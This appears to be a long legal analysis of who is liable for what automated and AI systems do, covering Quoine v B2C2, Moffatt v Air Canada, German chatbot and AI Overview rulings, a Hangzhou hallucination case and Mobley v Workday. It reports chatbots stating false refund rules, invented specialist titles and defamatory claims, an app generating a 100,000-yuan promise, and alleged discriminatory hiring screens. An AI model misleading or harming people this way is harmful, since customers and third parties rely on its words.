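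Thorley therefore had to examine what Boonen was thinking in June 2016. He accepted that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in a market with few orders. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would pay that price. He would have realised that if someone did, an error might be the reason, but he did not think it was the only possible reason. Thorley called the programming "opportunistic" but not sinister, and B2C2 won. He awarded damages, to be assessed later, instead of ordering Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that such an order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

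In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges upheld the trial judge's decision on the contract, although they rejected a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. They extended the relevant period to run from the programming up to the moment of the contract, and they counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise someone could discover a fault on the other side, leave the program running and keep the profit. They then asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a person making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that, and found that the evidence showed neither.

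The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about the circumstances of the deal, not about a term of the contract. Both programs had worked as their makers intended, but the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep functioning properly. The judges relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who thought he was buying old oats and got new ones. Such a buyer must still pay, unless the seller knows that the buyer thinks the contract itself promises old oats. Thorley had disagreed, treating the belief about price as fundamental to the contracts.

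The majority used a chain of comparisons to explain how the contracts had formed. An English judge had already held that insurers were bound by policies their software issued, and had likened the software to an automatic ticket machine in a car park. The machine's owner makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the motorist accepts by paying, whether or not the owner knows about it. In each case a person had fixed the terms, or at least the formula for them, in advance, so it makes sense to ask about the programmer.

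### "Outworkers, not overlords"

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He agreed that the common-law exception did not fit, but would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened in that market that night, and concluded that such a trader would have seen a gross computer error, as Boonen did when he wrote his email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who use them do not submit to every result they produce.

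Mance's main objection was that the majority's test required unrealistic foresight. To meet it, Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or believe in advance that every possible trade at his price must be a mistake. When two people bargain face to face, a judge considers the state of the market at the time, because that is how one of them can tell that the other has misspoken. Mance saw no reason to ignore the market just because both sides had used computers. He also gave the example of a mouse eating through the cable that carried the outside prices, in which case nobody would be at fault and the windfall would be just as undeserved.

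The majority replied that the traders had agreed to deal without knowing whether a contract would be made or on what terms. They had not agreed to a final review of each trade before it became binding, and a judge should not add one afterwards. Quoine could have reserved a right to cancel abnormal trades, as other exchanges had done and as Quoine itself did in September 2017. Thorley had listed seven precautions that Quoine had failed to take.

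This is a strong answer between professional traders, who can read an exchange's terms and go elsewhere, but a weaker one for someone who has downloaded a shopping app. It also means the doctrine of mistake will rarely apply to automated trading, since few programmers write a price believing that only someone making a blunder could accept it. Mance's test has a different drawback, because other people may already have relied on the trade. Before Quoine reversed the deals, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin. Mance noted that nobody had argued that those sales prevented the reversal.

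### The person behind the computer in American law

Long before Quoine, American judges had heard a company deny responsibility for what its computer had done. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969. At about 12.45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local representative about the accident. The representative forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or the time of payment. State Farm's claims staff heard about the accident within two days, but its computer had no record of the accident or the time of payment and reinstated the policy from 12.01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident.

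State Farm blamed the "inexorable processes of a computer" for renewing a policy. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit dismissed that argument: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm lost because its employees had known enough to refuse the renewal but had let it go out. The judges treated the computer's act as the company's and found the necessary knowledge in its staff. A shopper at home has no staff whose knowledge a court could use in this way.

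Legislators later addressed whether software can make a contract, but not how to treat questions of knowledge when it does. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a template for state statutes that every state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 allows the parties' "electronic agents" to make a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Massachusetts's version, published by its General Court as *Automated transactions; contracts*, has the same rule. These electronic agents are not agents in the legal sense, and the drafters' comments call them tools. Under section 9, a person is responsible for an electronic record that was that person's act, which according to the comments includes what the tool did.

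The act's drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and left judges to adapt the definition to them, but they did not write a new law of mistake. According to explanatory material published by the Alaska Legislature, the act is not a general contracting statute and does not change the substantive rules of contract. Likewise, under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction*, other applicable law determines the terms of an automated contract.

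The U.S. federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 does even less. It bars anyone from refusing to recognise a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not explain when an action is attributable. Its definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, includes any program used independently to start an action without a person reviewing it at the time. That easily covers a shopping assistant, but it does not settle whether the assistant acts for the user or for the deployer.

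The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is more direct. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws have no force until a country enacts them. This one covers AI systems as well as simpler programs. It attributes a system's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they have not agreed, to the person who uses the system for the purpose in question. But the other party may not rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Mance would probably have reached the same result under this rule, since Boonen's email shows how quickly an informed trader recognised the error.

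### A kettle that nobody programmed

The woman whose assistant bought the stovetop kettle would struggle to deny that a contract exists. The order went through her account, and section 14 removes the objection that she never saw it. If she pleads mistake, she has one advantage over Pulsar, because her assistant didn't order the electric kettle she asked for, whereas the programs in Singapore worked as intended. She would still lose under the Singapore rule, because nobody at the shop knew or had reason to know of the mistake.

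American contract law is a little more generous. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of judge-made law that many courts follow, a mistaken party can sometimes escape a contract if enforcing it would be unconscionable, even when the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake. That rule might have helped Pulsar, but it is unlikely to help with a kettle that cost less than $40.

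The programmer test has worked so far because the shop's software follows fixed rules that its staff wrote. Now suppose that the shop made the mistake. It meant to charge $390 for an electric kettle but typed $39, and the assistant bought one while the user was asleep. To get out of the sale, the shop must show that the buyer knew of the error or should have known. The user didn't know. The deployer's engineers connected the assistant to online shops, and the developer's engineers trained the model on a huge amount of text, but none of them picked a kettle or set a price. A judge could ask Boonen why he had typed the number 10, but there is no equivalent person to question about the assistant's purchase.

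Suppose also that the assistant's log contains the sentence "This price is probably an error." The shop's lawyer would want to rely on that sentence, but under the Singapore rule it does not count as anyone's knowledge. Thorley anticipated this difficulty and confined his ruling to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. He left open the case of an artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

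The important fact about B2C2's software was that a person had decided the price it would ask, so determinism is probably the wrong test. Engineers can remove the deliberate randomness from a language model so that it gives much the same answer each time, but nobody will have chosen that answer. A judge who defines the rule by repeatability may end up questioning engineers who know nothing relevant.

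Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to count his knowledge as the firm's. The woman with the kettle has never met the developer's engineers, so even if they know that AI agents sometimes buy wrongly priced goods, it would be odd to hold that knowledge against her. General awareness was not enough even against Boonen, who worked for the company that made the profit.

### Three possible repairs

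A judge could look at the user's instructions instead of the programmer's intentions. This works well in extreme cases. A user who tells an assistant to hunt for pricing errors and buy before the shop notices shows the kind of intent the Singapore judges were looking for in Boonen's code. But most people's instructions are short and do not mention the other side's mistakes. A judge can't tell from "Buy an electric kettle for under $40" what the user would have thought of a $390 kettle priced at $39. Instructions are also private. If the stovetop order failed because it departed from them, every shop would bear the risk of conversations it cannot see, and customers who changed their minds would have a reason to give a different account of what they had said.

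Under objective reliance, the approach behind Mance's dissent and the UNCITRAL rule on surprises, courts avoid that problem by considering what the other side could reasonably have believed. They already do something similar under apparent authority when they decide who answers for a chatbot's statements. The shop could rely on an order for one stovetop kettle because it looks ordinary, but an order for four thousand might not look ordinary. It is hard to decide how much the imaginary reasonable person knows. Mance gave his trader full knowledge of the market. Someone who also knew the woman's instructions would spot the wrong kettle at once, while someone who knew only what the shop knew would see nothing odd. The result can therefore depend on how much knowledge the court assumes, which the test does not specify. The majority also worried that in a fast market, nobody could safely resell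 anything until a judge had considered whether the price was believable.

The remaining option is a right to undo errors regardless of what anyone knew. Section 10 of the uniform act already gives this right to individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A woman who typed 11 instead of 1 might qualify, but she probably would not if her own assistant had chosen badly. An ordinary confirmation page would defeat her claim in any case, because it offers a chance to correct the error, even though the assistant just clicks through it. A legislature could extend the right to purchases by AI agents. The European Union already lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

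Sellers would object to paying for faults in software they did not choose, and would pass the cost on to all customers through higher prices. Deployers would have less reason to make their assistants accurate if shops absorbed the cost of returns. The idea is close to unworkable for cryptocurrency trades, because the currency may have been resold several times within minutes. For kettles these problems look bearable, particularly if the deployer has to pay the return postage. Objective reliance seems the better general rule, since it does not depend on what a programmer knew and it protects people who took an ordinary order at face value. Under that rule, though, the woman would be left with the stovetop kettle and could only hope to claim against the company that supplied the assistant.

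## Moffatt v. Air Canada: who is bound by what a chatbot says

Many companies use software to answer customers' questions, and a customer who acts on a wrong answer may have only a screenshot as evidence. The best-known case about such an answer, Moffatt v. Air Canada, was over a few hundred Canadian dollars.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the answer, a passenger who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt also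 telephoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed claiming it after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before flying home. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read the evidence without holding an oral hearing.

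In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot, and did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The famous "separate legal entity" phrase is therefore Rivers's paraphrase. The airline's actual argument was even odder, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their employees tell customers. Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

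### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. In Canada, a person making this claim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's statement was untrue or misleading, that the defendant made it carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

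Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer was plainly wrong. On reliance, the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers asked why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or have to check one part of a website against another.

Rivers wrote much less about carelessness. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and he seems to have inferred a lack of care mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the airline's web page. The decision may not have gone beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, though Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step beyond that law. Moffatt's conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have been repeating a sentence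 that an employee had typed.

Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between the full fares and what he calculated the reduced fares would have cost. Two $10 arithmetic errors made the award $20 too low. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put claimants where they would have been without the false information. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, yet he awarded roughly what the chatbot had offered, which comes close to enforcing a promise.

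### A small case with many readers

The decision does not bind any court, or even other members of the same tribunal. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court as if a judge there had made it, but that only helps with collecting the money. In an email to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, and expected many similar cases. Business Law Today acknowledged that the ruling did not come from a court but still drew lessons for companies from it.

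Lawyers cite *Moffatt* partly because they have had few other cases to cite. Few people sue over a wrong fare, and a company that loses such a case has little reason to pay for an appeal. Lawyers also cite it because any company with a chatbot might be tempted to try the airline's argument. More than two years after the decision, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) still paired *Moffatt* with a new German judgment.

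That judgment carries more authority because it came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, on 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published it. The case concerned a cosmetic clinic whose directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", are doctors but have no specialist qualification in plastic surgery. When somebody asked the clinic's chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes and offered an appointment. Its answers to later questions included two specialist titles that do not exist. These claims had never appeared on the clinic's website.

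The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The judges replied that a company can act through technical means, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held about software that assembled contracts. They also noted that the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the association complained, by having the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally and adding a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. They concluded from this that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot before the complaint. The judges did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

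The association sought an order under unfair-competition law, so it did not have to find a patient who had relied on the answers. The judges allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final in June.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In China, a man surnamed Liang lost a case that looks similar at first. In June 2025 he asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and its answer included false information about a campus. According to the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), Liang corrected the app, but its replies still said that the campus existed. It then generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if the information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's own admissions information, the app's reply acknowledged the error and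 included a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court announced its judgment against Liang in late December 2025, and the press reported it in January. The court had not published the full text by February, when lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarised the reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Liang mainly argued that the offer bound the company as a declaration of intent, an expression of the will to take on a legal obligation. The court answered that only people and organisations can make such declarations, and that the app could not deliver one for the company as its agent, representative or messenger. Sixth Tone adds that, in the court's view, the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

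The judges also looked for evidence that the company had used the app to communicate a promise it had already decided to make, and found none. This resembles the search for the programmer's intentions in *Quoine*. And they held that Liang could not reasonably have relied on the offer, given how people generally understand AI output.

Liang's claim for careless misinformation also failed. The court classed the app as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and had used industry-standard accuracy measures. The court did not expect the company to check every answer to every possible question. Liang had also suffered no actual harm.

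The two results are compatible. Moffatt bought tickets because of a statement about the airline's own refund rules, which Air Canada was best placed to know. Liang asked the Chinese company's app about a campus the company did not run, already knew the app was unreliable when it produced the offer, and lost nothing. Air Canada presented no evidence that it had taken care, whereas the Chinese company presented a lot. If Liang's app had belonged to the university and misstated its application deadline, his claim would have been much more like Moffatt's.

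The reasoning in the two cases is harder to reconcile. Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, so it didn't matter that the chatbot was not a legal person. The Hangzhou court treated the app's lack of legal status as a reason not to attribute its words to the company. If a court relied on that reason alone, a shop whose chatbot offered a refund could keep the customer's money by arguing that software cannot declare anything.

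### Apparent authority without a person

Apparent authority is one way to distinguish Moffatt's claim from Liang's without relying on the software's legal status. Suppose a clerk at an airline's airport desk tells a passenger that she can claim the bereavement fare after her trip, although the airline has privately forbidden its clerks to say so. A court would first look for something the airline itself did to suggest that the clerk could speak for it, such as giving him a uniform and a desk under its sign, because the clerk's own claim to have authority does not count.

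The court would then ask whether those signs led the passenger to reasonably believe that the clerk could state the fare rules. Some courts also require her to have acted on that belief and been worse off as a result. If she succeeds, the airline must honour what the clerk said, regardless of its private instructions to him. Her claim would fail if the clerk had offered her $14,000 for any mistake in his answers, because a reasonable passenger would not believe that a desk clerk could promise that.

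Almost every step in establishing apparent authority concerns the company and the customer, so replacing the clerk with software changes little. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website and invited questions, and a traveller could reasonably think the answers about fares came from the airline. But apparent authority, strictly understood, makes one person's act count as another's, and a chatbot performs no legal act that could count as the airline's. The Restatement (Third) of Agency likewise treats computer programs as their users' instruments, not as legal agents.

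A judge can avoid this problem by treating the words on the screen as the company's own, rather than an intermediary's, and asking what a reasonable customer would have understood the company to mean. Courts already interpret contracts this way, and the owner of a ticket machine is bound on much the same basis. So apparent authority probably does not strictly apply to a chatbot, but its test of reasonable belief can still be used. Under that test, Moffatt wins, and Liang loses for the same reason as the passenger with the $14,000 promise.

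Companies may respond with warnings that make it less reasonable for customers to believe a chatbot. The Hangzhou court gave such warnings weight. In Hamm, the clinic argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges disagreed, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. The German court's view seems better for a company's statements about its own prices, staff and rules, because the company can check those few facts and a general warning does not tell the customer which answer is wrong.

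### Google's answer about a publisher

Apparent authority does not help people who never dealt with the company. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and unanswered letters. It had confused the publisher with other firms, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publisher.

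On 28 May, a Munich trial court granted the publisher and a related company most of the injunction they had requested. The judges in LG München I (2026) had to choose between direct and indirect liability. Someone who causes an infringement directly is liable without proof of fault. A search engine that only helps people find other sites' content is liable indirectly, and only after it learns of an obvious violation.

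The judges put the overview in the first class because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked sites. They treated the claims as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The Federal Court of Justice had held that search engines had no general duty to check content, because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich judges thought that people could manage without AI summaries, and that Google could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone. If Google were not liable, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the linked sites had not made the false claims.

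Google argued that users know they should follow the links. The judges compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A false headline that makes sense by itself is unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also gave no hint that it might be unreliable.

The court was less ready to treat the summary as Google's own when considering free speech. Google could invoke freedom of expression in principle, but that freedom weighed little against the publisher's reputation because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. Security Management reported that such statements have no free speech protection, which goes further than the judgment. It also quoted Google as saying the decision was "not yet final". Google announced an appeal.

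Four days later, in LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view. A perfume company objected to AI summaries that named cheap imitations of its scents. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user sees such a summary as a new format for search results, and that the search company neither steers its content nor adopts it. The rulings differ partly because a trademark claim requires the defendant to use the mark in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also reported what other sites had published, whereas the Munich summaries contained made-up claims. But the courts also disagreed about what an ordinary user would understand.

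Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German courts converging on direct liability, but the rulings it lists do not include Berlin's. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds Berlin's approach closer to how AI search works in practice. It also suggests that another part of the Munich judgment may matter more to search companies: the expectation that they check a summary against its sources after a complaint. The publisher in the Munich case had complained, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google would have been liable without a warning.

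### Page, clerk, contractor or publisher

Rivers's comparison with a web page works well for a company's statements about itself, but it leaves out a difference that matters to negligence. A person can proofread a web page, so a wrong refund rule there suggests that somebody was careless. A language model composes each answer afresh and can produce a wrong rule despite careful testing. A court that follows *Moffatt* will have to decide whether such testing is a defence.

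Comparing a chatbot to a clerk is closer to how customers experience it, and it limits the kinds of promise they can reasonably believe. But the comparison can mislead a court into looking for fault by the chatbot itself, because vicarious liability requires the clerk to be at fault and software cannot be.

Air Canada's defence depended on the chatbot being something like a separate contractor, but the comparison fails because a chatbot cannot pay damages. The clinic in Hamm had used an actual contractor, a consultancy, to build its chatbot, and the judges held that the clinic was responsible for the consultancy's work too.

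Comparing the company to a publisher suits false claims about people who don't use the chatbot, since they have agreed to no terms and seen no warnings. The comparison is harsh on a company whose software answers millions of questions before any editor could read the answers. That harshness matters less when the claimant seeks an order to stop rather than damages.

None of these cases involved an AI agent reading the chatbot's answer. Suppose the woman's AI shopping assistant had asked the shop's chatbot about returns before she bought the stovetop kettle, and the chatbot had wrongly replied that the shop accepted them within 30 days. She never saw the reply, so a judge would have to decide whether she relied on it through her assistant. Rivers thought it unfair to expect a grieving traveller to compare two parts of a website, but the shop could argue that the woman's assistant might have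 compared them in a second.

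## Mobley v. Workday: when a software vendor is a legal agent

A company that supplies a chatbot can be a legal agent, although the chatbot itself cannot. The leading American case concerns Workday, which sells personnel software to employers. A rejected job applicant says that employers let Workday decide whom to turn away, and that Workday must therefore obey the same discrimination laws as the employers.

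### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's platform and has been rejected every time. He applied to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that he says matched the one he was already doing there on contract.

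In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, under federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anybody intended it. District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024) reported that Mobley had relied on his own experience, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he thought discriminatory. Lin let him try again, and he filed a fuller complaint in February. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, filed a brief supporting him.

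The statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. That July, Lin (2024) ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that the new complaint plausibly described Workday as an "agent". Turning down applicants is traditionally an employer's job, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed part of it to Workday, whose software rejected some people and recommended others. He had received rejection emails in the middle of the night, which made it plausible that no human had looked at his application. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held outside companies liable for work that employers delegated to them, such as running a pension plan. Those courts based their decisions on which job the employer had delegated and ignored how the outside company did it, so Lin saw no reason to treat screening by AI differently from screening by a person.

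She gave two examples of vendors that would not qualify as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, or sends its rejections by email, the companies that supply the spreadsheet and the email program take no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin dismissed Mobley's separate claim that Workday was an "employment agency". The statutes use that term for businesses that find workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

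By May 2025, four other applicants over forty had joined Mobley. That month, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) let the plaintiffs invite others to join the age claim. Members of such a collective have to opt in. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the plaintiffs had to clear only a "low bar", and Workday could contest the group again later.

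Workday said that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the same 1.1 billion as applications processed. Either way, the figure counts applications rather than people, and it does not show how many an AI feature had scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

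### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeal courts had already taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March, HR Dive (2026) reported, and in early July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the ruling that an appeal would not "materially advance" the end of the case. If a higher court eventually agrees with Workday, the age collective will fail without any ruling on who is a legal agent.

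On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute to proceed. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as a legal agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, a company that does an employer's regulated work is liable for its own conduct.

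The plaintiffs now want to represent wider classes of applicants, and Workday filed its opposition on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as a legal agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

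In 2024, Lin inferred a common cause from Mobley's failure with so many different employers, all of them Workday customers. That inference was reasonable when she had to assume that his allegations were true. But according to Workday, the plaintiffs reported in their declarations the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If most of the employers who turned the plaintiffs down were not using the software to screen anyone, Lin's inference would be much weaker. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and so far nobody has proved that Workday discriminated or that it was anyone's legal agent.

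### The company and its software

Mobley sued Workday, and both Lin and Chang argue that the company is liable. Some of the language around the case still suggests that the software is the legal agent. Lin compared giving work to "an automated agent" with giving it to a live human one, and Chang ends by asserting that the algorithm was always the agent. In June 2026, Lin more carefully described the actor as "Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools".

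Under section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, only a legal person can be a principal or a legal agent. According to the commentary, a computer program therefore cannot be either. If a program malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the malfunction. The commentary describes this as the position "at present", which leaves room for a legislature to change it.

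A judge can call the software a tool and its supplier a legal agent in the same case without contradiction. Mobley and Workday disagree about who was using the tool. Mobley says Workday used it to do work that employers had delegated, while Workday says the employers used it themselves, as they might use a spreadsheet.

### Assent, acting on behalf, and control

Lin did not analyze the Restatement's definition of a legal agent, because under the decisions she followed, the only question was whether an employer had delegated one of its traditional functions. Chang thinks the definition is the ruling's real foundation. Congress did not define "agent", so under the presumption from *Reid*, the word has its judge-made meaning. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court applied the same presumption to "employee" in a pension statute.

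Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, the principal and the legal agent must both assent to the arrangement, and the legal agent must act on the principal's behalf and be subject to the principal's control. Assent is easy to find on both sides here because an employer signs a contract with Workday and uploads its job advertisements, and Workday provides the service. A contract clause denying that Workday is a legal agent would not settle the matter, because under section 1.02 judges look at what the parties actually arranged.

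Chang treats the next element, acting on the employer's behalf, as uncontested because screening serves the employer's hiring goals. But serving someone's goals is not enough to make a legal agent, since a window cleaner also serves the customer's goals. The Restatement also describes the relationship as fiduciary, meaning that a legal agent owes the principal loyalty, but Workday has more than 11,500 customers, some of whom presumably compete for the same staff. Mobley's complaint offers a better argument, which is that the platform dealt with outsiders in the employer's place when it handled applicants on the employer's own website and rejected them for the employer's jobs.

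Control is harder to show. Employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them being applied, and Lin used a similar point against the company. Workday had relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as "agents" of their employer. One reason was that employers control their supervisors closely, so suing the employer is enough. Lin replied that nobody had alleged that Workday was under its customers' "tight control". This helped Mobley get around *Miller*, but it is awkward for him under section 1.01.

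Chang answers that the Restatement requires a right of control, which a principal can hold without using. The Restatement's commentary says that someone can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgment. The software makes the moment-to-moment choices, but an employer can end Workday's contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule a particular rejection. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and presents the term as a label for Lin's reasoning, not a new doctrine.

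An independent contractor can also be a legal agent, as a lawyer in private practice usually is. This answers the main objection, which is that a supplier is an independent contractor if the customer can neither direct nor monitor its methods. Close control over how someone works matters mostly to whether they are an employee, whose wrongs the employer is liable for under section 7.07. Chang cites a federal appeal decision that contrasts the "minimal level of control" in an ordinary relationship between principal and legal agent with the far more intrusive control that makes someone an employee.

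A better version of the objection is that Workday is not a legal agent at all, just a business selling a service. Two of Chang's examples don't answer it, since any customer can cancel a contract or ignore the result. A principal, unlike an ordinary customer, has the right to give further instructions while the work is going on. Reconfiguring the software comes closest to giving such instructions, and Workday's November filings help the plaintiffs on this point. Workday argues that the applicants' experiences differ too much for a class action because each customer switches on and configures the features for itself, which is also evidence of the customer's control.

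Workday could reply that the more a customer configures the software, the more it resembles Lin's spreadsheet. To be a legal agent, Workday must have had real discretion while its customers kept the right to direct it. Human recruiters often work on those terms, so Chang seems right that the control element can be met. Whether it was met may well differ between an employer that adjusted every setting and one that kept the defaults. Workday makes this point when it argues for judging the matter job by job.

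### Loper Bright and the Ninth Circuit

For forty years, federal judges accepted a regulator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, two weeks before Lin's ruling. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. If Mobley's theory had depended on the regulator's opinion, it would now be weaker.

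Chang shows that it did not. Lin relied on the words "any agent", the structure of the statutes and earlier decisions. *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, and the presumption in *Darden* is one of those tools. Chang's argument is convincing, although Workday's own argument from *Loper Bright* was about whether applicants can bring age claims. Lin rejected Workday's argument because the earlier decision she followed had not depended on deference to the regulator.

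*Miller* looks like the more serious threat. Workday reads it to mean that "any agent" makes employers liable for what their legal agents do, without making those agents liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits. She gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. On Workday's reading, the vendor could not be liable either, so no one would be liable for the discrimination.

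That is a strong reason for Lin's reading, but a higher court may not adopt that reading. Chang calls Workday's use of *Miller* "a regional outlier", but Lin sits in that region and is bound by Ninth Circuit decisions. The appeal decisions that favour Mobley come from the First, Second and Eleventh Circuits. *Miller* did not concern outside companies, so the Ninth Circuit would have to decide whether *Miller*'s reasoning extends to them.

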